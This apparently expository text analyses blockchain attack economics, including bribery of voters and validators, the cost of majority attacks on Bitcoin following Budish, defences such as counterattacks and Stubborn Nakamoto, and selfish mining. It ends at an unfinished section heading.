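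| Your vote | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | P | 0 |
| False answer, no bribe | 0 | P |
| False answer, with bribe | P + ε | P |

Without the bribe, voting with the majority is best, so there are two equilibria. The bribe makes voting for the false answer better whichever way the majority votes. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins unanimously and the attacker owes nothing. The same argument applies to a blockchain committee that pays validators for voting with the winning side.

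The table leaves out the case in which your own vote decides the result. In the LessWrong discussion of DanielVarga (2015), *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a reader called Woett doubted that the false vote is dominant, since the game seems to have more than one equilibrium. A small calculation supports the doubt. Suppose there are 101 voters, with P = 1 and ε = 0.1. If 51 vote for the truth and 50 against, nobody gains by switching. A true voter who switched would make the false answer win and still earn 1, while a false voter who switched would earn 1 instead of 1.1. The attack fails, and the attacker owes the false voters 55 in total. If the voters also hold coins that would lose value after a successful attack, each of the 51 true voters strictly prefers not to switch.

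Such an exact split is hard to arrange, so the bribe remains dangerous, but the example shows that the briber pays nothing only in the equilibrium where the bribe works.

### Whether the briber can pay, and whether others can outbid them

The attacker must convince the voters that it has the money. With 101 voters, the most it could owe is 1.1 for each of 50 false voters, or 55. Buterin's follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), describes SchellingCoin as vulnerable to an attacker willing to commit a large enough sum. A voter who expects everyone else to tell the truth, and thinks the attacker will pay with probability z, compares an expected 1.1z for lying with 1 for telling the truth. The bribe works on that voter only if z is above 91%. Doubling the promise to 2.2 lowers this to about 45%, but the attacker must then show that it has 110.

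*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers what happens when defenders offer bribes too. Suppose a defender pays each true voter a bonus of 0.2 if the truth wins. Telling the truth alongside an honest majority now earns 1.2, compared with 1.1 for accepting the attacker's bribe, so honesty is an equilibrium again. But the defender is at a disadvantage, because it has to spend about 20 on every vote, while the attacker can raise its promise to 1.3 without spending anything, as long as it can show that it has 65.

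The defender could instead copy the attacker and promise 1.1 to true voters if the false answer wins. Every voter then wants to be in the minority. In the equilibrium where all voters randomise equally, each side wins half of the time, and the side that loses the vote pays up to 55. Attacking is no longer free, and it is worthwhile only if winning is worth more to the attacker than the payout after losing. However, half of the attacks would still succeed, which is poor protection for a payment system.

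### Bribes for obedience and bribes for success

Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) trace the study of bribery attacks on blockchains to a 2016 paper by Bonneau. An ordinary bribe requires trust, because whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return. Soóki-Tóth and Seres point out that a blockchain contract can remove the need for trust by exchanging the payment for proof of the requested behaviour, such as a signature. *Too Late to Slash* describes the "Pay-to-Win" framework, in which many people can jointly fund a contract that pays participants only if the attack succeeds.

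Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, distinguish guided bribes from effective bribes on proof-of-stake chains. A guided bribe rewards a validator for following instructions, whatever the outcome. An effective bribe rewards it only if the attack succeeds. For a bribe b, an honest reward r and a certain penalty S, a simple version of the game has these payoffs:

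| Validator's choice | Too few others attack | Enough others attack |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the protocol | r | 0 |
| Accept a guided bribe | r + b − S | b − S |
| Accept an effective bribe | r − S | b − S |

Without a penalty, any guided bribe breaks the honest equilibrium, because a validator gains b by attacking even if no one else does. An effective bribe pays a lone attacker nothing, so honesty remains an equilibrium, but attacking together is also an equilibrium. If the penalty S is larger than the bribe b, following the protocol is best in every case. To overcome the penalty, a briber who needs 34 of 100 validators, each with 32 ether at stake, would have to spend more than 1,088 ether.

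Karakostas and colleagues show that slashing can prevent some bribery attacks, but they assume that valid evidence always leads to slashing. *Too Late to Slash* disputes that assumption for coalitions large enough to keep the evidence off the chain. The penalty also shrinks if a successful attack would lower the price of the coin. After an 80% fall, a stake of 32 coins is worth what 6.4 coins were worth before. A validator whose choice doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds loses only that amount by taking part, because the price falls either way.

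Newman (2023) argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that dividing computing power among many small miners, usually considered a safeguard, can make bribery cheaper. Budish had estimated the cost of bribing miners from what they expect to lose if the attack succeeds. Newman shows that an attacker can pay much less by arranging the attack so that each small miner barely affects its chance of success. Suppose that each of 100 equal miners would lose 100 if the attack succeeded. If the attacker recruits exactly 51, the attack needs every one of them, so each wants at least 100, or 5,100 in total. If it recruits 60 and each changes the chance of success by only one percentage point, a bribe just above 1 covers each miner's expected loss, for a total of about 60.

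### How a contract can overcome distrust

Colluders without a contract have to trust one another to take part. In the committee of seven, each of the three attackers gains 10 if the attack succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, while honest validation earns 1. Joining is therefore better than staying honest if the attack has more than a 40% chance of succeeding, which requires each of the other two attackers to be more than 63% likely to take part. If the attack needs exactly 34 validators and the payoffs are the same, each of the other 33 must be more than 97% likely to take part.

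A contract can remove most of this risk by calling off the attack unless enough nodes sign up. If the attack is called off, a node that signed up earns the same normal reward as one that didn't. If the attack goes ahead, the nodes that signed up collect the bribe and the rest may get nothing. Signing up is never worse than staying honest and is sometimes better, so honesty is weakly dominated. Once exactly enough nodes have joined, each of them would lose money by leaving, which makes collusion a strict equilibrium.

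*Too Late to Slash*, a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the participation game), proves a general result of this kind. An outsider, called the magnate, can fund a contract on a separate blockchain to make honesty weakly dominated and collusion a strict equilibrium on any blockchain that relies on incentives. The result requires the magnate to have enough money and a reason to spend it. In the simple version above, ignoring the contract also remains an equilibrium because a node that signs up alone gains nothing, but this equilibrium is fragile because signing up also costs nothing.

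The magnate's reason may lie outside the blockchain. Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, cite Ford and Böhme's argument that someone who has bet against the coin can profit from an attack that ruins it. A model that counts only gains and losses on the chain would treat this person as Byzantine.

### Shutting out other nodes without a bribe

Yeo and Zhang show that nodes may collude even if nobody pays them. A group with enough voting power to run the chain ignores everyone else's messages and divides all the rewards. One node proposes this in public, the others reply with their voting power, and the group closes once it is large enough.

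Suppose ten equal validators each earn 10% of the rewards, and seven are enough to run the chain. If seven of them shut out the other three, each of the seven earns about 14.3%. For a validator who sees the proposal, joining is never worse than refusing, because everyone still earns 10% if too few join, and a validator who refused earns nothing if the plan succeeds.

Yeo and Zhang prove that joining and stating one's true voting power is a subgame perfect equilibrium: each node's strategy is a best response at every stage of the game, so no node relies on an empty threat. A node gains nothing by exaggerating its power, because its rewards depend on its real power and the exaggeration might lead the group to start with too few votes to run the chain. Yeo and Zhang assume that nodes can't control the order in which the group accepts them, and that no single node is large enough to block the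 group by staying out.

The attack creates no new rewards. The validator who proposes it has a guaranteed place, and the other nine compete for six places. Each of the nine has a two-in-three chance of earning 14.3% of the rewards, an average of 9.5%, which is less than the 10% they started with. They join because they fear the others will. If four of the nine could commit to refusing, the group would never reach seven, but no single validator gains by being one of the four.

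The model's weakest assumption is that the coin's price doesn't move as long as the number of excluded nodes stays below a known threshold. On a public chain, people would probably notice if three validators with 30% of the votes disappeared at once, and the three would have good reason to complain. If the coin then lost more than 30% of its value, even the seven remaining validators would earn less than before.

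## Pricing a majority attack under proof of work

A briber needs to know what an attack will cost, and a modeller can estimate this under proof of work. Anyone can buy or rent computing power, and competition among miners ties the amount of power on a chain to the block reward. Budish used this link to calculate how much a chain must pay miners to make a majority attack unprofitable. The argument first circulated in 2018 as *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, and Budish published the full version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

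### Deriving the condition

Let p be the reward for a block in dollars and N the number of units of honest computing power. Running one unit for one block-time (ten minutes on Bitcoin) costs c, including electricity and the cost of owning or renting the machine.

One unit wins the next block with probability 1/N, so it earns p/N on average. If this is more than c, new miners join, and if it is less, some leave. Entry and exit stop when

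Nc = p.

Miners as a group therefore spend the whole reward competing for it. Budish puts Bitcoin's average reward in recent years at about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day.

Now suppose an outsider brings in A times the honest power, with A above 1, and runs it for t block-times. This costs AtNc. If the attack is worth V, it doesn't pay as long as

AtNc > V.

Substituting p for Nc gives

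p > V/(At).

In the earlier notation, V is the gain G of a single attacker who is sure to succeed, and AtNc is the cost C. C is a flow cost, because the attacker pays only for the hours the attack lasts, but the chain has to pay p for every block, whether or not anyone attacks.

If miners make a profit, Nc is less than p, and the chain is less secure than one would infer from its reward. The condition is then still necessary but no longer sufficient.

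### Why the cheapest attack uses more than 51%

An attacker with barely more power than the honest miners will eventually overtake them, but this may take a very long time. Budish's base case is a double spend in which the attacker makes payments over six blocks and the recipients wait six more before handing over the goods. The attack therefore lasts at least 12 block-times. If the secret branch is i blocks behind at that point, it needs another (i + 1)/(A − 1) block-times on average to get ahead, where A is the attacker's power divided by the honest miners' power. Making up one block takes an average of 20 block-times when A is 1.05 and 2.3 when A is 1.43.

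Too much power is also wasteful, because the attacker mines far more blocks than necessary while waiting for the goods. The table gives Budish's figures for the base case, with costs in dollars assuming a reward of $250,000.

| Honest power brought in (A) | Attacker's share of the total | Block-times needed (t) | Cost in block rewards (At) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51% | 56.6 | 59.4 | $14.9 million |
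| 1.20 | 55% | 19.7 | 23.6 | $5.9 million |
| 1.43 | 59% | 14.0 | 20.0 | $5.0 million |
| 2.00 | 67% | 12.2 | 24.4 | $6.1 million |
| 5.00 | 83% | 12.0 | 60.0 | $15.0 million |

The cheapest attack uses about 59% of the total power and takes a little over two hours. A 51% attack takes more than nine hours and costs three times as much.

These figures apply to an attacker who runs the same amount of power from start to finish. Someone who can rent a lot of power at short notice could spend less by waiting until the honest miners have produced all 12 blocks. An attacker with five times the honest power would then make up 13 blocks in 13/4 = 3.25 block-times, at a cost of about 16 block rewards instead of 20. As A grows, the cost falls towards 13 rewards. Budish's base case therefore somewhat understates the reward needed on a chain with a large rental market.

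### What the condition means for Bitcoin

If At = 20, the reward for each block must be at least 5% of V. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, so security costs 720% of V per day, or about 263,000% per year. Deterring a $1 billion attack would require paying miners $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year. At 2,000 transactions per block, that is $25,000 per transaction, regardless of the transaction's size. Deterring a $40 billion attack would take $105 trillion a year, roughly world GDP in 2023.

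Bitcoin's current reward is 3.125 bitcoins per block plus fees. Without the fees, the condition holds only for attacks worth less than 20 × 3.125 = 62.5 bitcoins, whatever the price of a bitcoin. At $80,000 per bitcoin, the reward is $250,000 and the limit is $5 million. The next halving, due around 2028, will cut the limit to about 31 bitcoins unless fees rise enough to compensate.

Bitcoin has carried far larger payments than this. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, list one from May 2019 worth $1.37 billion. They suggest that the parties to such payments may know and trust each other, or may be the same person moving coins between wallets. But an attacker could spread the fraud over many smaller payments, so limiting the size of each payment wouldn't solve the problem.

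The condition does not depend on the number of transactions, so fitting a thousand times as many into each block would cut the cost of deterring a $1 billion attack from $25,000 to $25 per transaction. Budish considers this a promising response, but notes that a busier chain may also give attackers more to steal.

### The same argument as a one-shot game

Budish also gives a single-round version. Each of n players chooses how much computing power to run and whether to be honest or attack. A player who attacks with more than half of the total power gets V, and everyone else gets nothing. If nobody does this, the players share p, the total reward over the time an attack takes, in proportion to their power.

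Suppose a unit of power costs 1 to run and p is 100. Honest players won't run more than 100 units in total, because they would lose money. An outsider can therefore take V by running slightly more than 100 units. Honesty can be an equilibrium only if this attack is unprofitable, so p must be at least V when there are many players. Budish's exact bound for n players is p ≥ V/(1 + 1/n), so with ten players p must be at least 91% of V.

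This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose V is 80, so an outsider would lose 20 by attacking. A miner who already runs 40 of the 100 units needs to exceed only the other 60. By running just over 60 units, this miner gains almost 20, whereas honest mining yields no profit. Concentrated mining can make an attack profitable even when p is larger than V. Moroz and colleagues report that in February 2020 four pool operators together controlled most of Bitcoin's computing power, although pool members often own the machines and can leave.

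### Why trust from repeated dealing is cheaper

Two businesses that trade regularly have a different reason to be honest. Suppose they make one deal per period and each gains 1 from every honest deal. Either could cheat once for a gain of b, but the other would then never deal with it again. If a deal in the next period is worth δ times as much as one today, the relationship is worth 1/(1 − δ), and cheating doesn't pay if b is at most this amount. With δ = 0.99, cheating doesn't pay for any gain up to 100.

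Under free entry, miners earn no profit, so an attacker has no future profits to lose. Deterring a theft of 100 therefore requires the chain to spend 100 in every period.

Repeated dealing isn't enough for high finance either, because the profit on a transaction is usually tiny compared with the sum that changes hands, so banks also rely on collateral and courts. Budish's main point here is that courts offer economies of scale, since a court can deter fraud in millions of transactions without hearing a case about each one. He estimates that trust costs American finance at most 0.1% of transaction volume, based on a generous $1 trillion a year in costs and at least $1 quadrillion in transactions. The comparison is rough, since the $1 trillion includes police work and financial services that have nothing to do with preventing theft.

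### Why a successful attack may cost nothing

An attacker whose branch becomes the longest chain collects the rewards for the blocks in that branch, as well as the proceeds of the fraud. The calculation so far has left out these rewards and compared only the proceeds with the cost of computing power.

Block rewards can cover the entire cost of the attack. The attacker does AtN units of work, and a block takes N units on average, so the work produces At blocks and earns Atp in rewards. The work costs AtNc, which also equals Atp because Nc = p, so the net cost is zero. In the base case, the attacker spends $5 million on 20 blocks and gets $5 million back in rewards.

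Raising the reward doesn't deter an attack, since it increases the attacker's costs and income equally. Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024), in *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, prove a similar result and show that extra confirmations and careful monitoring don't help either, because the attacker can wait until the merchant has accepted the payment before starting to mine the other branch.

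The proof relies on three assumptions.

This pricing assumes that the attacker's computing power costs no more than anyone else's, but renting a lot of it at once may drive up the price. In February 2020, Moroz and colleagues found that NiceHash, a rental marketplace, offered suitable power equal to only 0.5% of Bitcoin's total. For Expanse, a small currency, it regularly offered 70 times the total. The assumption was therefore far from true for Bitcoin, but quite reasonable for some small chains.

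**The difficulty of mining doesn't change during the attack.** Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only about every 2,000 blocks, so a branch of 20 blocks has roughly a 1% chance of reaching an adjustment. If difficulty did rise by 43% on the attacker's branch, the same work would produce 14 blocks instead of 20, for a net cost of six rewards, or $1.5 million. The adjustment rule may even help an attacker. Leshno and colleagues point out that difficulty tends to rise as machines improve, so an attacker could start a branch from an old block and mine at its lower difficulty.

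The calculation assumes that the attack doesn't lower the coin's price. A fall would reduce the value of both the attacker's mining rewards and the coins the attacker has taken back. This seems the least realistic assumption for a large currency, although Moroz and colleagues note that the price fell after one attack on a small coin, barely moved after another and rose after a third.

Suppose the attacker pays a fraction x more than honest miners for computing power and the price falls by a fraction d. The attack pays when

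(1 − d)V > (x + d)Atp.

If both fractions are 10%, the net cost in the base case is $1 million, and an attack pays once V exceeds about $1.1 million. The earlier limit of $5 million left out the attacker's block rewards, so it can be much too high.

Gans and Halaburda add transaction fees to the model and, according to Budish and Leshno and colleagues, find that an attack can have a slightly negative net cost for an existing miner. The attack then makes money even if the miner steals nothing. The attacker can see every transaction the honest miners have processed and collect the fees on all except those the attack invalidates. In early 2020, Bitcoin's fees came to only 0.5% to 2.5% of the new coins in a block, so the advantage was small. It will grow if fees make up more of the reward.

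### When the attacker's machines lose their value

Budish's explanation for why nobody has attacked Bitcoin, if attacks can be this cheap, is that its miners use specialised chips. These chips compute Bitcoin's hash function extremely fast but are useless for almost anything else. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would provide about 0.05% of Bitcoin's computing power, so an attacker would have to own specialised machines. If the attack ruined Bitcoin, those machines would be nearly worthless. This loss is a stock cost, and it is much larger than the flow cost.

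The total value of the mining machines follows from the free-entry condition. Budish assumes that owning a machine costs 50% of its price per year in interest and depreciation, or about 0.0008% per block. If machines account for 40% of mining costs and electricity for the rest, the machines must be worth 0.4/0.000008 = 50,000 block rewards, or $12.5 billion at $250,000 per block. Retail prices for mining machines in 2023 implied a similar total, about $11.5 billion.

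An attack that costs 50,000 block rewards is 2,500 times as expensive as one that costs 20. To deter an attack worth $1 billion to the attacker, the reward would have to be only $20,000 per block, or about $1 billion a year instead of $2.6 trillion. Bitcoin already pays miners more than $10 billion a year.

Mining machines can become worthless even if the coin's price doesn't fall to zero. Of every $100 in rewards, $60 pays for electricity and $40 for the machines. If the price falls permanently by 20%, the reward drops to $80 and the electricity still costs $60, which leaves $20 for the machines and halves their value. If it falls by 40%, the reward covers only the electricity, and the machines are worthless.

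### Attackers who don't bear this loss

The stock cost deters only an attacker who owns the machines and can't use them elsewhere. An attacker who rents them returns them after a few hours, and the owner bears the loss. An owner who foresaw this would refuse to rent them out, or charge more. But small owners may rent them out anyway, because their own choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds. Small miners accept cheap bribes for the same reason.

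Leshno and colleagues work this out for many tiny miners. The attacker uses a contract on another blockchain to offer slightly more than p for each block on the attacking branch, and directs the ordinary block rewards to itself. Each miner earns more by joining, whatever the others do, and the rewards offset the payments, so the attacker's net cost is close to zero. If the community then refused to use the coin, those rewards would become worthless and the cost would go back up to about p per block, but the attacker still would not have to compensate anyone for ruined machines. The argument is weaker for large miners, who know the attack may depend on them.

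A machine specialised for one hash function can also mine any other coin that uses it. Bitcoin Cash uses the same function as Bitcoin, and Moroz and colleagues calculated in 2020 that one large Bitcoin pool could supply more than three times Bitcoin Cash's entire computing power. A miner could attack Bitcoin Cash and then return to mining Bitcoin with machines worth as much as before. The stock cost therefore gives little protection to the smaller of two chains that share a hash function.

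### Profiting from the collapse

An attacker can even profit from the collapse by holding a short position, which is a bet against the coin made, for example, by selling futures contracts. Budish reports that in April 2024 traders held about $9 billion of Bitcoin futures on CME, a regulated American exchange, and about $24 billion on the main cryptocurrency exchanges.

Suppose an attack halves the coin's price. An outsider who had bought $12.5 billion of machines would need a $25 billion short position to break even. That would be most of the short side of the market, and other traders would probably notice. A miner who already owned half the machines would need a short position of about $12.5 billion.

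An attacker who rents mining machines would need far less. In the base case, renting costs $5 million and earns block rewards worth $2.5 million after the fall in Bitcoin's price. A short position of only $5 million covers the difference, even without a double spend. The difficulty of renting enough machines is what protects Bitcoin from this attacker, but Moroz and colleagues expect rental markets to grow.

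Miners also have an innocent reason to hold short positions, which is to protect themselves if the price falls. But Moroz and colleagues point out that the larger a miner's short position, the greater its incentive to attack. A miner who is fully insured would not lose money from a price collapse, so the prospect of one would no longer deter it from attacking.

A saboteur, such as a hostile government, may not need to make a profit, and the stock cost won't deter one who values Bitcoin's destruction at more than $12.5 billion. Budish therefore considers the risk of collapse a poor foundation for a financial system, because greater certainty that an attack would destroy the currency deters thieves but attracts saboteurs and short sellers.

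It would be better to destroy only the attacker's capital, but Budish and colleagues prove that protocols like Bitcoin's can't destroy it without also harming honest miners. This is one reason people are interested in confiscating stakes under proof of stake.

### Waiting longer

Recipients can make an attack more expensive by waiting for more confirmations. The next table uses Budish's figures for attacks of different lengths. The first column is the number of blocks in which the attacker makes payments plus the number the recipients wait for. The limits in the third column do not account for the attacker's block rewards.

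| Blocks | Required reward, as a share of V | Largest attack deterred at $250,000 per block | Yearly cost of deterring a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (1 hour) | 8.55% | $2.9 million | $4.5 trillion |
| 12 (2 hours) | 5.00% | $5.0 million | $2.6 trillion |
| 36 (6 hours) | 1.99% | $12.6 million | $1.0 trillion |
| 144 (1 day) | 0.57% | $44 million | $301 billion |
| 1,008 (1 week) | 0.09% | $275 million | $48 billion |

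Waiting a week makes security much less expensive, but protecting against a $1 billion theft still costs $48 billion a year. The wait also has to be long compared with the period over which the attacker can make payments. Budish considers an attacker who can double spend as much in each block as honest users normally transfer. If recipients wait a day and the attacker makes payments for an hour, security costs 3.3% of honest transaction volume, about the same as a credit card fee. The cost rises to about 80% if recipients wait only an hour and the attacker makes payments for a day.

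Waiting longer before accepting a payment multiplies the attacker's net cost, so it has no effect if that cost is zero. It is most useful for large, infrequent transfers on chains where attackers face real frictions. People could make smaller payments through another system and periodically settle the totals on the blockchain, but they would then have to trust that system.

### Fighting back

A victim with access to the same rental market could recover the money by mining on the original branch until it was the longest again. Moroz and colleagues model this as a game in which an attacker and a defender, such as an exchange, take turns either paying for another attack or giving up. Every attack lowers the price of the coin, so the disputed money is worth less each time. If the defender gives up, its reputation also suffers.

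Suppose the disputed payment is worth $10,000, each attack has a net cost of $2,500, and each lowers the coin's value by 10% of the original price. The first attack would make a profit of $7,500 if the defender did nothing. The attacker's fourth attack, the seventh overall, would be the last that could make a profit, because the payment would by then be worth only $4,000. But the defender could answer it and recover $3,000 for $2,500. The attacker would foresee this and not make the fourth attack. The defender would then be sure to win by answering the third, so the attacker wouldn't make that one either. The same reasoning rules out the first two attacks, so the attacker never attacks.

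The result depends on who has the last profitable move. If each attack costs $3,500 instead, the attacker can still profit from the seventh attack, but the defender would lose money by answering it. Reasoning backwards from that point, the defender should give up immediately, and the theft succeeds. But if giving up would cost the defender $1,500 in reputational damage, the defender will answer the seventh attack even at a loss of $500. Moroz and colleagues prove that the threat to counterattack always works if the reputational damage is greater than the value the payment loses with each attack, here $1,000.

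*ADESS* (2023) restates the contest as a war of attrition, in which both sides decide after every block whether to pay for another. The contest ends only because the model assumes that continuing becomes less profitable over time. Moroz and colleagues mention that an earlier analysis by Vorick, which did not make this assumption, concluded that counterattacks would not deter attackers.

Budish accepts the game theory but objects that every large user of Bitcoin would have to be ready to launch a majority attack at any time. Moroz and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, though they found signs of counterattacks on a small currency, Bitcoin Gold, in early 2020. They also note that an attacker who robs several victims at once has more at stake than any one of them, and so more reason to keep fighting. Short sellers are also a problem for the model, because each round of fighting lowers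 the coin's price, which reduces the value of the disputed payment but increases the profit on a short position.

### Refusing to reverse a payment

Leshno and colleagues offer a different explanation for Bitcoin's safety. If an attacker replaced the public branch, people would notice and could agree to restore the old one. The attacker would have paid for the computing power and gained nothing. As evidence, they mention that Ethereum, whose community once changed its ledger to return stolen funds, has not suffered a double spend, while Ethereum Classic, whose community rejects such interventions, has suffered several. But Ethereum Classic also had much less computing power and used the same mining algorithm as Ethereum, which would explain the difference just as well.

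They then build part of this response into a protocol called Stubborn Nakamoto. Miners still extend the longest chain, but each node follows stricter rules for accepting a block as final. Let D be the longest time a message can take to reach every honest node.

1. When a block is a set number of blocks deep in the longest chain, the node marks it as certified.
2. The node waits for 2D. If it has seen no conflicting block that another honest node might have certified, it makes the block final and never reverses it.
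3. If it has seen such a block, it halts. It checks for conflicts again 4D after certifying the block.

Suppose D is 10 seconds and Alice's node certifies a block at noon. Bob's node will receive Alice's branch by 10 seconds past noon. Bob's node has to wait 20 seconds after certifying a block before making it final, so to make a conflicting block final before Alice's branch arrives, it must have certified that block more than 10 seconds before noon. But then Bob's branch would have reached Alice's node before noon, and her node would have halted. The two nodes therefore can't make conflicting blocks final, however much computing power the attacker has.

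A double spend against these nodes is impossible as long as messages arrive within D, so neither the reward per block nor the price of mining machines affects safety. Liveness still requires an honest majority. It also limits how long D can be, even though a longer D is safer, because Leshno and colleagues' proof requires that miners find fewer than half a block on average in 2D. At Bitcoin's block rate, D must be under two and a half minutes. With D at one minute, honest miners need about 56% of the computing power instead of just over half.

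An attacker with a majority can still make the nodes halt by publishing a conflicting branch. Leshno and colleagues suggest letting nodes that were already online ignore a branch that appears too late. But a node that joins afterwards can't tell which branch came first. To restart the system, the community has to announce a new starting block, which it can copy from the records of any one honest node. Leshno and colleagues prove that some outside help of this kind is unavoidable, but argue that the requirement is modest because the users of any blockchain must agree on its first block anyway.

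Budish asks what a system without a trusted authority adds if it needs one to recover. A bank that had lost billions might not want to leave the decision to "the Bitcoin community". This objection seems stronger against improvised rescues of Bitcoin than against Stubborn Nakamoto, where the community only has to copy an existing record and can't choose whose payment to cancel. But people would still have to agree on which node was honest, and an attacker could run nodes with false records and claim they were genuine.

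Halting the chain also costs the attacker money, because it must mine a conflicting branch deep enough for certification, and the restart makes that branch's rewards worthless. If certification takes six blocks, the attacker loses at least six block rewards, or $1.5 million at $250,000 per block. A thief would have no reason to pay that, but a short seller might if each halt lowered the coin's price.

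## Finding deviations that pay a miner without a majority

A double spender profits by reversing a payment, and is sure to succeed only with a majority of the computing power. A miner with a third of the power, and sometimes much less, can gain by publishing its blocks late, without reversing any payment. The protocol requires miners to publish blocks at once, but other nodes can't enforce this because they don't know when a miner found a block.

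### Selfish mining, state by state

In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) describe a strategy they call selfish mining. The selfish miner, or pool, withholds each block it finds and mines on top of it. Honest miners keep extending the public branch, and much of their work ends up in blocks that the chain later drops. The selfish miner's next move depends on its lead, the number of blocks by which its secret branch is ahead of the public one.

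| Situation | Selfish miner finds the next block | Honest miners find the next block |
|---|---|---|
| No secret branch | Keeps the block secret, for a lead of 1 | Honest miners earn 1 block |
| Lead of 1 | Lead grows to 2 | Selfish miner publishes its block, creating a tie |
| Tie between two published blocks | Publishes at once and earns 2 blocks | 1 block each if the new block extends the selfish miner's, 2 for the honest miners if it extends theirs |
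| Lead of 2 | Lead grows to 3 | Selfish miner publishes everything and wins |
| Lead of 3 or more | Lead grows by 1 | Lead shrinks by 1, and the selfish miner publishes one block |

Suppose the selfish miner finds three blocks in a row and the honest miners then find two. The selfish miner's branch is now only one block longer, so it publishes it all. Everyone switches to that branch, and the honest miners earn nothing for their two blocks. Miners can include the payments from those blocks in later ones.

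The selfish miner risks losing a block only when its lead is 1. If the honest miners then find a block, two branches of equal length compete, and each honest miner works on the one it heard of first. The share of honest computing power that works on the selfish miner's block is γ.

### How large the miner has to be

Eyal and Sirer define a miner's payoff as its share of the blocks that end up in the chain. For a miner with a share a of the computing power, where a is below one half, selfish mining gives a share of

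R = [a(1 − a)²(4a + γ(1 − 2a)) − a³] / [1 − a(1 + (2 − a)a)].

An honest miner's share of the blocks is a, so selfish mining is better when R > a, which simplifies to

a > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If honest miners never build on the selfish miner's block in a tie, γ is 0 and the threshold is one third. The next table shows what happens to every 100 blocks found in that case.

| | Selfish miner with 40% | Selfish miner with 30% |
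|---|---|---|
| Blocks the selfish miner finds | 40 | 30 |
| Of these, blocks that stay in the chain | 34.1 | 21.5 |
| Blocks the honest miners find | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, blocks that stay in the chain | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| Selfish miner's share of the chain | 48.4% | 27.3% |

The 40% miner loses 15% of its own blocks but destroys 39% of the honest miners' blocks, so its share of the chain rises. The 30% miner loses 28% of its own blocks and destroys only 18% of theirs, so it would do better to mine honestly.

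A higher γ helps the selfish miner. If γ is one half, the threshold falls to one quarter, and the 30% miner gets 32.7% of the chain. If γ is 1, the selfish miner never loses a tie, and the strategy pays for a miner of any size. Eyal and Sirer argue that a selfish miner could push γ up by running many non-mining nodes that relay its blocks faster than competing ones. As a remedy, they propose that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which fixes γ at one half.

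They also warn of a snowball effect. With γ = 0, a selfish pool with 40% of the power earns 21% more than its fair share, and one with 45% of the power earns 45% more. Honest miners would therefore want to join, and existing members would want to let them in, until the pool had a majority. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2018), in *On profitability of selfish mining*, object that miners could respond this way only if they knew what the pool was doing, and that the network would then probably take countermeasures. The later version of *Majority Is Not Enough* lists two signs of selfish mining, an unusual number of abandoned blocks and blocks published in quick succession, but warns that neither is easy to measure.

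### Why the strategy loses money at first

A miner can gain a larger share of the chain without earning more. In the table, the 40% miner keeps only 34 of its 40 blocks but uses as much electricity as before, so at first it earns less.

Grunspan and Pérez-Marco therefore measure profit per unit of time. They prove that no strategy for earning block rewards can beat honest mining as long as the difficulty stays the same. The reason is that a miner can't be paid for more blocks than it finds, its power and the difficulty determine how many it finds on average, and an honest miner is paid for all of them. (The proof ignores accidental forks, which cost honest miners an occasional block.)

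Selfish mining pays later because of how Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty. The software counts only blocks in the chain, so when many blocks are abandoned and the chain grows more slowly, it responds as if miners had left. After 2,016 blocks, it lowers the difficulty so that blocks again arrive every ten minutes. From then on, the selfish miner's share of the chain determines its income.

| 40% miner, γ = 0 | Share of the chain | Blocks earned per day |
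|---|---|---|
| Mining honestly | 40% | 57.6 |
| Selfish mining, before the adjustment | 48.4% | 49.1 |
| Selfish mining, after the adjustment | 48.4% | 69.7 |

*The Convergence Rates of Blockchain Mining Games* (2021) finds that honest mining is an equilibrium if miners maximise revenue and mining has no marginal cost. Miners who instead maximise their share "get a bigger portion of a smaller cake", as in the middle row of the table. Eyal and Sirer's measure is right for the bottom row.

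If δ is the factor by which selfish mining slows the chain before the adjustment, the time needed to break even is

R(δ − 1)/(R − a) × 2 weeks.

For the 40% miner, δ is 1.42, so the first adjustment comes after about 20 days instead of 14. By then the miner has earned 975 blocks, while honest mining would have earned 1,144. At $250,000 per block, it is $42 million behind. It then earns about 12 more blocks a day than it would by mining honestly, so it breaks even after another 14 days, or 34 days in all.

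Smaller miners generally wait longer for selfish mining to become profitable. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculate that this takes ten weeks for a miner with 10% of the power and a γ of 0.9, and almost two years for one with 1% and a γ of 0.99. According to *Incentive Attacks in BTC* (2025), researchers regard this delay as one of the main reasons selfish mining is rare. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025) does document one campaign.

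The calculation also assumes that the coin's price and everyone's computing power stay the same. If the price fell by more than 17%, the 40% miner would earn less than it did from honest mining at the old price. A change in computing power might help the selfish miner, because after the adjustment honest miners earn 14% less than usual. If electricity makes up 60% of their costs, as Budish assumed, they can still afford to run their machines but not to replace them. The selfish miner's share of the power would then gradually increase.

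Grunspan and Pérez-Marco propose including abandoned blocks in the difficulty calculation. In the example, the software would count all 2,860 blocks found instead of the 2,016 in the chain, and the difficulty would not fall. Selfish mining would still be possible, but it would never pay. This seems a better remedy than random tie-breaking, which only changes how large a miner must be to profit. However, honest miners would have to record proof of the abandoned blocks they see.

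### Other ways to exploit the difficulty adjustment

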